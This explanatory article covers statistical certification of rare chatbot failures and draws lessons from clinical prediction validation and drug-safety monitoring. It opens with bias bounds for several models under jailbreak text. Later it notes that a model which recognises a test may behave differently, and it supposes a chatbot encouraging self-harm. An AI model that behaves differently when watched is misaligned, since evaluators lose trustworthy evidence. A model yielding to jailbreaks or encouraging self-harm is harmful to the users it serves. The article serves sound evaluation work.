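| Model | Unbiased with plain prompts | Average bounds with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|
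| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80% to 96% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 44% to 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 22% to 42% |

Ordinary testing would have made all four models look almost equally unbiased. The certificates show large differences under attack, but they are too weak to establish that bias is rare. Even if all 50 trials are unbiased, the interval is 93% to 100%, which allows bias in up to 7% of cases. The detector agreed with human judgements only 76% of the time, so the true rates are even less certain.

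The averages in the table also combine 250 separate certificates, so a model could do well on average and still be heavily biased about one profession. Chaudhary and colleagues' framework can certify each pair separately, and those results would matter more to someone using the model for that profession.

Certifying that a model treats groups equally is different from certifying that it is safe for each group. A chatbot that encourages self-harm equally often among men and women is dangerous to both. A chatbot can also fail five times as often for one group as for the other, at rates of 0.05% and 0.01%, and still meet a threshold of 0.1% for both. *Lumos* (2025), a newer certification framework, also checks bias by comparing paired replies, so the support company would need a separate bound on self-harm failures in each group.

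### Refusing to certify a group

A company can certify the groups for which it has enough evidence and make no claim about the rest. Li and Yu (2026) apply this rule to medical images in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*. In one test, their system used images of skin lesions to recommend what doctors should do next. An error meant recommending routine follow-up for melanoma or squamous-cell carcinoma, two serious skin cancers.

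With a permitted error rate of 5%, the system passed for the two cancers together and for melanoma alone. It made no errors in the 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, but Li and Yu refused to certify it for that group because the upper bound on its error rate was 21.6%, after correcting for the many system versions and claims they had tested. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 6.9%, still above the 5% limit. With the correction, they would have needed 199 cases without an error to certify that group.

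Reducing the permitted rate to 1% made even the overall claim impossible to certify, because the test would have required at least 1,015 serious cases without an error and there were only 344. Li and Yu then report the observed results and label them as not a certificate.

The support company could do the same for Welsh. It could publish the pooled bound of 0.10%, state that the 0.1% limit is not certified for Welsh speakers, and report that their 150 clean conversations give a bound of 2%. Leaving Welsh out of the report would mislead readers, who would probably assume that the overall certificate applied to Welsh speakers too.

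Refusing to certify the chatbot for a group doesn't protect its members if the company serves them anyway. Withdrawing the chatbot from Welsh speakers would avoid the risk but deny them a service that others receive. The company could instead have Welsh-speaking staff check every reply before sending it, which would protect customers and produce graded trials. At 150 conversations a month, collecting the 2,995 clean ones needed for a 0.1% limit would take about 20 months. By then the company may well have replaced the model, and it would have to justify using the old evidence for the new one.

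## Whether the methods for validating patient predictions carry over

Many of the precautions that medical statisticians take when validating predictions about patients also suit chatbot testing well. Their main measurements are harder for a certifier to reuse, because they assess predicted probabilities and require many cases of the bad outcome.

### What a patient-level prediction is

OHDSI, an international network of researchers who study health records, has a standard form for such predictions. In *Patient-Level Prediction*, a chapter of the network's handbook, Rijnbeek and Reps reduce each problem to the question of which patients in a defined group will have a particular outcome within a particular time.

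Their worked example concerns ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug that occasionally causes angioedema, a swelling that can stop a patient breathing. Before building a model, the researchers define:

- the group: patients taking an ACE inhibitor for the first time, with at least a year of earlier records and no previous angioedema
- the starting date: the day they begin the drug
- the outcome: angioedema
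- the time window: from one day to 365 days after the starting date

The model may use only information from the starting date or earlier. It gives each patient a probability, such as 0.4%, of having angioedema within the window.

A good model should give higher probabilities to patients who later have the outcome than to those who don't. Statisticians call this discrimination and usually measure it with the AUC, also called the AUROC when used for probes. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and most published models score between 0.6 and 0.8.

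Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is a separate requirement. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave its ranking and AUC unchanged, but the model would then predict only half as many cases as occur.

In an external validation, researchers test the finished model, without refitting it, on data from outside the setting where its developers built it. An internal validation uses other data from the same source, so it cannot show whether the model works elsewhere.

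### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals use, sells a model that repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

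They examined 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

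Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can do well by that standard by detecting what doctors already suspect.

A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospitals tested this directly. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the AUC for three sets of predictions:

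| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The researchers suspect that the model was responding to signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and antibiotics. Its accuracy also varied widely between studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

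Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. These figures leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

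The new version is clearly better, but hospitals still can't copy one another's settings. The cutoff score for catching 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another.

### How many events a validation needs

Advice on sample size is usually given as a number of events, meaning patients who had the outcome. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, drew thousands of samples of different sizes from the records of more than two million UK patients. They compared six models' performance in each sample with their performance in the full data. They recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. They also cite a published validation with a single event, which reported perfect discrimination with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00.

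Later work replaced this rule with a sample size calculated for each study. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that precise estimates of calibration often need more than 200 events, and that the number depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe a method in which researchers first state the share of patients they expect to have the outcome, the model's likely performance and the precision they want. They then calculate the sample size needed for each performance measure and use the largest.

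Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validations of a covid-19 model to show the effect of using too small a sample. Each validation had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. The model was perfectly calibrated in the simulation, but among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated share who deteriorated ranged from about 60% to 100% across the samples.

### Why a clean result leaves calibration unmeasured

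A calibration study needs many failures, so it can require far more conversations than certification does. If the support chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations, observing 100 failures takes about 100,000 conversations, and observing 200 takes about 200,000. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes only 2,995 conversations if, as the certifier hopes, none of them is a failure.

The simplest check of calibration divides the observed number of events by the predicted number, so a ratio of 1 means that the predictions are right on average. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

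√[(1 − φ)/(nφ)]

where n is the number of cases and φ is the share with the outcome. When the outcome is rare, this is close to one divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 events, the 95% interval runs from about 18% below the estimated ratio to 22% above it.

In their covid-19 example, Riley and colleagues aim for an interval 0.22 wide, and 43% of patients have the outcome. This formula gives a sample size of about 420 patients. The same precision for a chatbot that fails in 0.1% of conversations would take about 318,000 conversations.

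The formula does not work when there are no events. Suppose the support company forecasts two failures per 10,000 conversations and then tests 3,000. The chance of seeing no failures is 55% if the forecast is exactly right, 17% if the true rate is three times as high, and 100% if the chatbot never fails. The company therefore cannot tell from a clean result which of these is the case. It also cannot calculate an AUC, because it has no failures to rank against the harmless conversations.

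A clean result can still show that predictions are too high. If a classifier's scores for individual conversations add up to 20 expected failures, and the scores are accurate, the chance of seeing no failures is at most about one in 500 million. A company that saw none would know that the scores overstate the risk, but not what they should be.

Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty in medicine. Angioedema affects between 0.1% and 0.7% of patients on ACE inhibitors, so finding 100 cases requires about 14,000 to 100,000 patients. OHDSI's researchers can find that many patients in existing records, where clinicians have already noted the diagnoses. A company that has not yet released its chatbot must generate and grade every conversation itself. Calibration methods are therefore better suited to the company's forecasts and risk classifiers, once it has enough real traffic, than to its certificate.

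Rare outcomes can also make a weak result look impressive. At one of the four health systems, 99% of the patients the new Epic model did not flag were free of sepsis, but so were about 98% of all patients studied there. Similarly, if one support conversation in 200 involves a customer in distress, a chatbot could encourage self-harm in a fifth of those conversations and still behave acceptably in 99.9% of all conversations.

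### Where the two kinds of testing differ

| | Validating a patient prediction | Certifying a behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the model produces | A probability for each patient | A reply or an action |
| What decides whether it was right | An outcome recorded later | A grader's verdict |
| Where the cases come from | A population of patients | Ordinary users, or people trying to cause a failure |
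| Whether the model reacts to the study | No | Possibly, if it recognises a test |
| What the study needs | Enough events to measure accuracy | Few failures or none |

Whether a patient counts as having had sepsis depends on the definition used, so patient outcomes differ less from graders' verdicts than they seem to. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored the new Epic model's predictions against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. Wong and colleagues used a definition that requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated, much as a poor grader misses failures. Chatbot failures are easier to recheck, because they are in the transcript and a second grader can read it at any time.

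The difference in where cases come from is more serious. Patients don't choose their symptoms to mislead a model, so a medical validation can treat its patients as a sample from a population. If people are trying to break a chatbot, its failure rate depends on their skill and persistence, and a sample of ordinary customers is little help in estimating it.

A sepsis model gives the same score for the same data whether or not anyone is studying it, but doctors react to its scores. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the alert appears in the record as a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how such treatment complicates checks on models already in use. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have prompted doctors to order the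 cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. They consider a large effect unlikely because diagnosis rates did not change and the hospitals already had alerts from the old version.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians. Medical validation is therefore most reliable before anyone acts on the predictions, whereas the most trustworthy evidence about a chatbot that recognises tests comes from real use. Even then, interventions can hide failures. If the support company hands risky conversations to human staff, it never learns how the chatbot would have handled them. It measures the failure rate of the chatbot and staff together, and the chatbot alone could fail much more often.

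### What a certifier can borrow

Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend checking that a study uses a prespecified or standard definition of the outcome, and that whoever determines the outcome does not know the information used to make the prediction. Clinicians should finalise their rubric before the support chatbot is tested and grade transcripts without knowing which version produced them.

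The sepsis studies also show why the timing of a prediction matters. If the company's risk classifier reads whole transcripts, including replies in which staff step in and offer a crisis line, it could identify nearly every dangerous conversation from those replies. To find out whether the classifier gives useful warnings, the company should test it only on the text that comes before anyone intervenes.

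Validation at new sites can expose a model that has learned the wrong thing. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient details, scanners and order priority, the AUC fell to 0.52. The model seems to have relied heavily on these factors, much as Santos-Grueiro's simulated agent relied on guardrails. Tests written by independent teams could reveal similar shortcuts in a chatbot, unless the teams all include the same misleading cue.

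An average over many sites can hide large differences between them. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting covid-19 deaths that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Overall, deaths were 0.65 times the number predicted, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A supplier that sells one chatbot to many companies could publish the same kind of interval for the chatbot's failure rate, and a new customer would learn more from it than from the average rate.

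Customers who adapt the chatbot would still need their own test. The same limitation applies to the sepsis model. All four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had tuned it first, so the results don't show how it performs untuned.

Checking subgroups and repeating the validation after a change also carry over, although subgroup checks need many tests when failures are rare. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, illustrates the need to repeat validation. In records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model predicted 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline, so monitoring the AUC alone would have missed the problem. A test that ranks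 chatbots correctly year after year could likewise give increasingly inaccurate failure rates.

Some medical teams write down in advance what would trigger a new validation. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan in which the team holds quarterly reviews and revalidates the model if the prevalence of the outcome shifts by more than 10% or the AUC falls below 0.72. A chatbot company could also set triggers in advance, but it couldn't use the 10% threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, it would have to grade about 1.6 million conversations in each of the two periods being compared. Visible changes, such as a new system prompt, are more practical triggers.

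### Whether any model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that prediction models are "never truly validated" because patients, and the ways clinicians measure things, differ from place to place and change over time. Even good results from dozens of hospitals could not guarantee that a model would work at the next one. *From bedside to bench*, a more recent paper on clinical AI, agrees that no tool can ever be fully validated and that researchers must repeat external validation as populations and care change.

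This argument rules out a permanent, general certificate, but not one limited to a named version, a stated distribution and a date. Van Calster and colleagues accept that a single study, which they call a snapshot, can give relevant information about one setting. A certificate that states all its parts, including these limits, is also a snapshot.

Readers may forget those limits. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may wrongly take "validated" to mean that a model is approved for use. "Certified" probably carries the same risk, so the company should quote the certificate instead of calling its product "a certified chatbot".

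### Drug trials and the side effects they miss

Drug safety is a closer parallel to certification than patient prediction is. A manufacturer gives a drug to a limited number of people, sees no cases of some serious side effect, and then sells it to many more. The trial puts an upper bound on the side effect's rate, and monitoring after approval has to find what the trial missed.

*Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, generally recommends giving a drug to 1,500 people before approval if it is for long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. If none of them has a particular side effect, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of 0.2% for the whole group and 3% for those treated for a year. The FDA accepts that "no preapproval database can possibly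 be sized to detect all safety issues".

Such a database can miss a serious harm, as happened with natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one-year results from two trials, according to *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*. Two trial patients then developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain disease that is often fatal. A review of everyone treated found a third case, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in February 2005.

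Natalizumab returned in June 2006 with a monitoring programme. *Toxicities of Immunosuppressive Treatment of Autoimmune Neurologic Diseases* reports that doctors then believed PML occurred only in people who had weakened immune systems or were taking natalizumab with another drug that acts on the immune system. In 2008, cases appeared in patients taking natalizumab alone. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 42 cases by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015. An early estimate put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 patients, but by March 2016 it was 4.15 in 1,000, according to *Catastrophic outcome of patients with a rebound after Natalizumab treatment discontinuation*.

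One reason for the increase is that the risk grows with the length of treatment, particularly after two years. A larger trial would have given a tighter bound on the risk in the first year, but no information about the third. A chatbot test has the same limitation if its conversations are shorter than real ones. The support company's 3,000 clean conversations set no bound on the risk when a customer returns to the same conversation every day for a month, unless the test included conversations like that.

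Monitoring also showed which patients were most at risk. People without antibodies to the virus that causes PML have an estimated risk of 0.07 in 1,000, according to *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*. For people with antibodies, the risk over six years is 17 in 1,000, or 27 in 1,000 if they have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. The average of about four in 1,000 describes neither group well. A company that monitors its chatbot's failures might find a similar pattern and restrict the chatbot for the customers or topics most at risk instead of withdrawing it.

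Drug monitoring depends heavily on doctors recognising and reporting side effects, and they miss some cases of PML. The company has an advantage over a drug manufacturer because a chatbot's logs can contain every conversation, and it can grade a random sample without waiting for complaints. But the chatbot keeps changing, so evidence about it may go out of date with the next version, whereas a decade of evidence about natalizumab concerns the same drug.

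In its guidance, the FDA also says a larger trial population may be appropriate if similar drugs have caused a specific serious side effect, or if the benefit is small. By the same reasoning, a regulator could require more trials of a chatbot whose previous version had encouraged self-harm.

The company should also decide before release how many failures would make it withdraw the chatbot. Suppose it grades 10,000 randomly chosen live conversations. If the true failure rate were at the certified limit of 0.1%, the chance of 16 or more failures would be just under 5%, so that many would be good evidence that the chatbot had exceeded the limit. For a harm as serious as encouraging suicide, the company may want to act much sooner, as natalizumab's manufacturer did after three cases.
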